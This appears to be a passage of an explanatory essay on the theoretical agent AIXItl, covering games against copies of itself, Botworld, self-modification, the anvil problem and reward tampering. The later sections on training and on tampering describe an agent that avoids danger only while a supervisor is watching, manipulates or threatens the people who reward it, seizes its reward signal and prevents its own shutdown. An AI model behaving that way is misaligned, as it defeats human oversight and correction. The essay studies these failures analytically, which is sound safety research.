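A candidate program may not need to simulate the world, with the agent in it, to predict the agent's score. *Self Modeling and Motivated Value Selection* (2015) includes an email in which Benja Fallenstein describes an idea of Bill Hibbard's. Suppose an agent's average score rises every time it upgrades its hardware. A model far too small to run that simulation can still learn this pattern and predict a better score after the next upgrade.

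AIXItl's candidates could make claims about future reward on the same basis. A short, fast environment program that links upgrades to rewards has a definite weight in ξ, and a candidate can count the rewards that program predicts as long as the program fits the history. Whether this is enough depends on how much of the copy's behaviour a simple rule can capture.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

In 2003, Yudkowsky told a mailing list on artificial general intelligence that he had a challenge AIXItl would fail and people could pass. The challenge was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which AIXItl plays against an exact copy of itself. He said that it was intuitively fair and physically possible, and that success would be judged only by reward. Before he revealed it, Shane Legg had guessed that it was a quiz about Gödel statements.

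In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), they are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3/4 for each | 0 for you, 1 for the other |
| You defect | 1 for you, 0 for the other | 1/4 for each |

A person facing an exact duplicate could reason that both would make the same choice, and that 3/4 is better than 1/4. Yudkowsky argued that AIXItl can't use this reasoning. He attributed the failure to "Golden correlations", a concept he said he had explained to only two people.

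Goertzel first responded to the claim that such problems exist with "I don't see this, nor do I believe it", though he also said he hadn't thought very hard about AIXItl. Yudkowsky treated the disagreement as a practice test, since AIXItl is completely defined and nobody can defend it by promising future features. He thought a designer who couldn't find the flaw was not ready to build a powerful AI.

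Years later, a commenter on an online forum objected that Yudkowsky was judging minds by a few cherry-picked games, when other games would make the same abilities useless or harmful. That is a fair point about ranking agents in general, but a single game is enough to refute a claim that an agent is superior to all bounded agents, provided the game is a fair comparison.

In any case, the challenge does not contradict Hutter's theorem, which compares claims made after the same history. In the challenge, a person plays against a person while AIXItl plays against AIXItl, so the two face different environments, and a copy of AIXItl may be a worse partner than a person.

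### Why AIXItl defects in a single game

If an environment program fixes the other player's move regardless of the agent's action, defecting earns 1/4 more than cooperating, whichever move it fixes. In another kind of program, called Mirror here, the other player makes the same move as the agent, so cooperating earns 1/2 more than defecting. If only these two kinds of program fit the history, cooperating has the higher value when Mirror has more than a third of their combined weight.

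An environment program that accurately simulates the copy gives AIXItl a reason to defect. In Hutter's model, the environment program receives the agent's action as an outside input. If the program runs p* to compute the copy's move, it gets the same result whichever action AIXItl considers. This is therefore another program in which the other player's move is fixed, and AIXItl earns more by defecting. The copy is in the same position, so both defect and each gets 1/4.

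The argument isn't quite complete, since Mirror is a simpler program and might have enough weight to make AIXItl cooperate. But AIXItl's definition doesn't ensure this, and without earlier games the weights depend on the programming language and on whatever else the agent has seen. I think Yudkowsky is right that AIXItl can't reliably use the fact that it is playing against itself.

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) shows that programs that read each other's code can cooperate in a single game. If each program simulated the other, the simulations would never end. Instead, each program can cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate with it. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that proves "if this statement is provable, then it is true" also proves the statement. Here, the statement is that two such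 programs cooperate. If it is provable, each program finds the proof and cooperates, so the statement is true. The system can prove this connection, so it also proves that both cooperate.

AIXItl also has a proof checker, but uses it to establish lower bounds on value. A proof that the other player will cooperate would only raise the value of defecting from 1/4 to 1.

### Learning to cooperate in repeated games

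The copies have a better chance if they play many rounds. Two exact copies that receive the same percepts make the same move every time, so Mirror always predicts correctly. Mirror is also short and fast, and a candidate can base its claims on it without simulating anything.

Suppose Mirror has weight 1/64 and a program in which the other player always defects has weight 1/8. No other programs fit the history, and 100 rounds remain. Consider two candidates:

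- **Defect** defects in every round. Its value is 100 · 1/4 · (1/64 + 1/8), or about 3.5.
- **Try** cooperates once. It continues to cooperate if the other player did the same, and otherwise defects from then on. Its value is 100 · 3/4 · 1/64 + 99 · 1/4 · 1/8, or about 4.3.

Both candidates can calculate these values exactly and prove them, so AIXItl and its copy both follow Try. They cooperate, which rules out the program that always defects, and they keep cooperating. Mirror starts with only an eighth of the other program's weight, but a single experiment risks little and the benefit could last for 99 more rounds. With fewer than four rounds left, AIXItl would defect.

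The full mixture contains many more programs, including one in which the other player always cooperates. This program makes defecting look attractive, but if AIXItl tests it by defecting, the copy defects in the same round, which rules the program out. A program that ignores the agent's action and has no rule for predicting changes in the copy's move must list them. Listing ten changes among 1,000 rounds takes nearly 80 bits, while Mirror needs no extra bits. A program that runs p* could also predict the changes, but it has to contain the text of p* and is too slow for any candidate to run.

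AIXItl would probably learn to cooperate through the simple hypothesis "the other player does what I do". But with an unfavourable universal machine, this hypothesis may have so little weight that AIXItl never cooperates, and so never receives the evidence that would change this. The copies may also follow different candidates in the same round because of small differences between them, such as cameras that show different walls.

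General theorems about learning in games don't settle this question. According to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, players in an infinitely repeated game converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium if each acts optimally given its beliefs and gives the other's actual policy a positive prior probability (a "grain of truth"). In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy.

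Two AIXI agents each act optimally under a mixture of computable environments, but that mixture doesn't include the other agent. It does include AIXItl agents, which don't act optimally under it. Even if the agents converged to an equilibrium, they might still not cooperate, because permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, Poland and Hutter (2005) compared two universal learning algorithms in repeated two-player games with two moves per player. One algorithm was Bayesian, and the other combined the advice of many experts. Both have strong long-run guarantees, but they behaved quite differently when the task was to find a good long-term strategy. We can therefore infer little from such guarantees about whether an agent will learn to cooperate.

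### Two games about the machine itself

AIXItl can choose the winning move in the copy dilemma, but in 2014 Soares described two games in which it can't. He set one in Botworld, a simulated grid whose robots run programs stored in numbered registers.

A robot called Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. The game lasts five steps, and Rob's reward is the value of the cargo in the left cell at the end. Omega will trade only if Rob commits in advance. Omega lacks the computing resources to simulate Rob's whole program, so it reads Rob's first eight registers, which must clearly show that Rob will drop its cargo in the next step and do nothing else.

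To win, Rob has to move right, rewrite the eight registers, drop its cargo, pick up Omega's and return home. A tiny fixed program can do this. But if Rob's registers contain AIXItl, Rob always loses, however large t and l are and however often the game is repeated. AIXItl's actions go only to the output register, and it can't change the registers that contain its own program.

Soares concluded that AIXItl is not superior to every agent bounded by t and l once the agents are inside the world. He conceded that an AIXItl outside Botworld could solve the problem if its job were to write Rob's program, so the failure comes entirely from putting AIXItl inside Rob.

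Because Omega's demand to read the code may seem artificial, Soares added a game in which heat reveals what the agent is doing. Rob can cooperate or exploit, but it must do an expensive computation to find out how to exploit. Omega can cooperate or defect:

- If both cooperate, each gets 2.
- If Rob exploits while Omega cooperates, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0.
- If Omega defects, each gets 1 whatever Rob does.

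Omega defects if it detects that Rob's computer has heated up, so a sensible agent would avoid heavy computation and get a payoff of 2. AIXItl runs all its candidate programs in every cycle, so its computer is always hot. Omega therefore always defects, and AIXItl gets a payoff of 1.

The heat game is the more serious objection, because it affects AIXItl even if nobody reads its code. Experience doesn't help, because AIXItl does about the same amount of computation whatever action it takes, so it never sees how Omega treats a cool machine. A candidate program that recommends computing less can't help, since AIXItl would still run all the others.

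### Giving AIXItl control of its own code

The obvious fix is to connect AIXItl's output to its program registers, so that its actions can change its code. Soares replied that the result is no longer AIXItl. Little can be proved about an agent that can choose new code for itself, and nobody knows whether the new agent will even have a model of its environment.

Alex Mennen, commenting on Soares's argument, expected such an agent to do very badly because it begins with no knowledge of self-modification and would almost certainly replace itself with something useless before it learned anything. Mennen thought every agent that starts without detailed knowledge of its world has this problem. The small winning program avoids the problem only because its author already knew the rules.

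Another commenter proposed a wrapper that protects AIXItl from its own mistakes. In each cycle, the wrapper takes these steps:

1. It gives AIXItl the current state of the robot as a percept.
2. AIXItl outputs a complete program as its action.
3. The wrapper saves a backup of itself and AIXItl, then runs the new program.
4. When the program finishes, the wrapper restores the backup.

AIXItl writes its programs in a language in which every program finishes, and those programs can't access the backup. AIXItl still only receives percepts and outputs actions, so Hutter's theorem about claims holds here. The agent doesn't know that the robot also contains AIXItl, but it can learn what the robot does when it runs various programs.

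The wrapper should work in the trading game. Omega checks only eight registers and allows any program in the others, so the backup can stay in those while the new program carries out the trade. The wrapper might also help in the heat game. If AIXItl chooses a simple program before the game begins, the computer has little to do during the game and can stay cool. But the problem remains if Omega is watching while AIXItl makes its choice.

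The commenter admitted that AIXItl has no control over the backup and no concept of losing it. The wrapper would fail if Omega insisted on inspecting every register or if an accident erased the backup. Soares agreed that someone could probably make a useful variant of AIXItl, but he considered this a backwards way to study self-modification and preferred models designed for the purpose.

One of the models he recommended comes from Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), which defines intelligence for an agent that its environment computes and can modify, and that has only the time and space the environment provides. Under this definition, AIXItl would get no credit for claims it announced after its computer had failed, and its setup phase would use up some of its available time. The definition describes the problem more accurately than Hutter's does, but it gives no procedure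 for finding a good agent, which AIXItl was meant to provide.

### Death and damage

*The Problem with AIXI* asks what would stop an AIXItl robot from dropping an anvil on itself. The critic in the dialogue argues that AIXItl can't consider that it might die. It may learn that smashing its camera changes the picture, but it expects percepts to continue in some form. If the lens is dirty, it might even expect a clearer view after smashing the camera.

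This claim is too strong for Hutter's mixture, which includes environment programs that stop producing output and so give no further reward. If programs that stop when the anvil falls have a large weight, dropping it has a low value.

AIXItl can't gather direct evidence for these programs. As long as it is running, a program whose percepts end after the anvil falls fits the history no better than one whose percepts continue, so their relative weights depend on which is simpler, given everything AIXItl has learned about its body.

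The defender suggests training. A human supervisor could reduce the reward whenever the robot starts to lift the anvil or approaches a cliff, so that it learns to avoid danger without any concept of death. The critic raises three objections:

- The supervisor can only teach AIXItl about dangers that the supervisor recognises.
- AIXItl may think that a large reward at the bottom of the cliff is worth a small penalty on the way.
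- AIXItl may notice that the penalties occur only when the supervisor's hand is near the button, and go to the edge when nobody is watching.

These objections apply to most agents trained by reward. People also have to learn about deadly risks without dying first, but they can watch others die and conclude that the same could happen to them. The critic thinks AIXItl can't draw this conclusion because it doesn't model itself as one of the machines it observes.

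According to a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed the matter with him, Hutter thinks the anvil problem won't matter in practice, because an agent can watch itself act through its own camera, much as a person sees their own hand while writing. On this view, the agent would then form a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions.

That seems reasonable for arms, wheels and cameras. A robot that has seen its arm stop working after several knocks can predict that a heavier blow would end its rewards. But the exception matters, because AIXItl's computer is the part that produces and stores its actions. A world model could treat the computer as an unimportant box and still predict everything the robot has experienced so far.

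### Tampering with the reward

The reward also reaches AIXItl through physical parts, such as a button and a wire, which its actions can change. Hutter wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent may manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. He considered this a general problem of successful AI, not one specific to AIXI. If there are no people to manipulate, AIXI might interfere with the reward signal directly. He thought it would probably avoid this, as most people avoid hard drugs, because tampering is unlikely to help it survive in the long run.

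The comparison with drugs depends on the damage they do. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.5 per cycle, the maximum is 1, and 1,000 cycles remain. Honest work earns 500 in total. An agent that takes control of the reward signal gets 1 per cycle for as long as it survives. If tampering either destroys the agent at once or does no harm, tampering is the better choice when the chance of survival is above 50%. An agent that planned carefully could also improve its chances by preventing anyone from switching it off, as *The Problem with AIXI* expects.

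The proof requirement doesn't protect against a policy seizing its reward signal. VA(p) only limits how much reward a policy may claim, whether that reward comes from useful work or from a short circuit. A policy with a guaranteed way to seize the signal could even have an advantage, because a constant maximum reward is easier to prove than the result of a long, complicated task.

### Agents that predict their own actions

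*AIXI and Existential Despair* describes a more unusual failure. A computer in an indestructible box, connected to the outside world by wires, runs an approximation of AIXI. The agent learns physics and works out that it is a computer. According to the post, it will then probably doubt that its decisions have any effect and begin to behave erratically.

One environment program might take the agent's action as an input, while another ignores that input and calculates the output signal by simulating the physics of the computer that runs the agent. Both fit the history if the computer works as designed, but in the second, every action leads to the same reward.

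This program adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it doesn't change which is best. This becomes a problem if it and similar programs have nearly all the weight, because unusual programs with tiny weights then determine the choice. AIXItl may be less vulnerable than the post suggests. A program that simulates all of AIXItl is too slow for the candidates to run, so they generally can't confirm that it fits the history. They have to base their claims on faster programs, many of which take the action as an input.

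Recent theories include the agent's own actions in what it predicts. In 2025, Cole Wyeth and Hutter formally analyzed several of the failures that occur when an agent is part of its environment. They focused on a variant of AIXI that uses one universal distribution over the whole history, including both actions and percepts. This agent predicts what usually follows when it takes a certain action.

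This changes the single game against a copy. Suppose only two programs fit the history, one with weight 1/32 in which both players cooperate and one with weight 1/4 in which both defect. If the agent assumes that it cooperates, only the first program remains and the expected reward is 3/4, while if it assumes that it defects, the expected reward is 1/4. So it cooperates, even though it had considered defecting much more likely.

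The calculation must divide by the total weight of the programs that fit the chosen action. Without this division, cooperating would be worth 3/4 · 1/32 = 3/128 and defecting 1/4 · 1/4 = 8/128, and the agent would defect just because it expected to. Hutter left this kind of division out of V. In this variant, a candidate's running total would no longer be a safe lower bound, so the candidate would need a separate bound on the divisor before it could prove a claim.

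AIXItl suits this approach better than AIXI in one respect. AIXItl and a computable world together produce a computable history, so the universal distribution contains a program that prints all of it, including AIXItl's actions. The usual convergence bound then applies to those actions as well as to the percepts. This argument doesn't work for AIXI, because no program prints AIXI's actions in every computable world.

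Also in 2025, Meulemans and colleagues developed a theory of Bayesian agents that predict both their percepts and their own actions, and so are uncertain about themselves as part of the world. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about others that run similar algorithms. This leads to new kinds of equilibrium, including cooperation that agents with separate models of themselves and the world can't reach. An earlier agent, Self-AIXI (2023), also predicts its own actions, but does so to replace much of AIXI's exhaustive planning with learning.

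These results don't carry over directly to AIXItl. They concern agents that choose the best action under their own predictions, whereas each AIXItl candidate's claim assumes that the candidate will stay in control. Even if Patient's input included a thousand earlier games in which Hasty displaced it, its claim of 10 would still be valid, because VA(p) doesn't depend on what AIXItl will actually do next.
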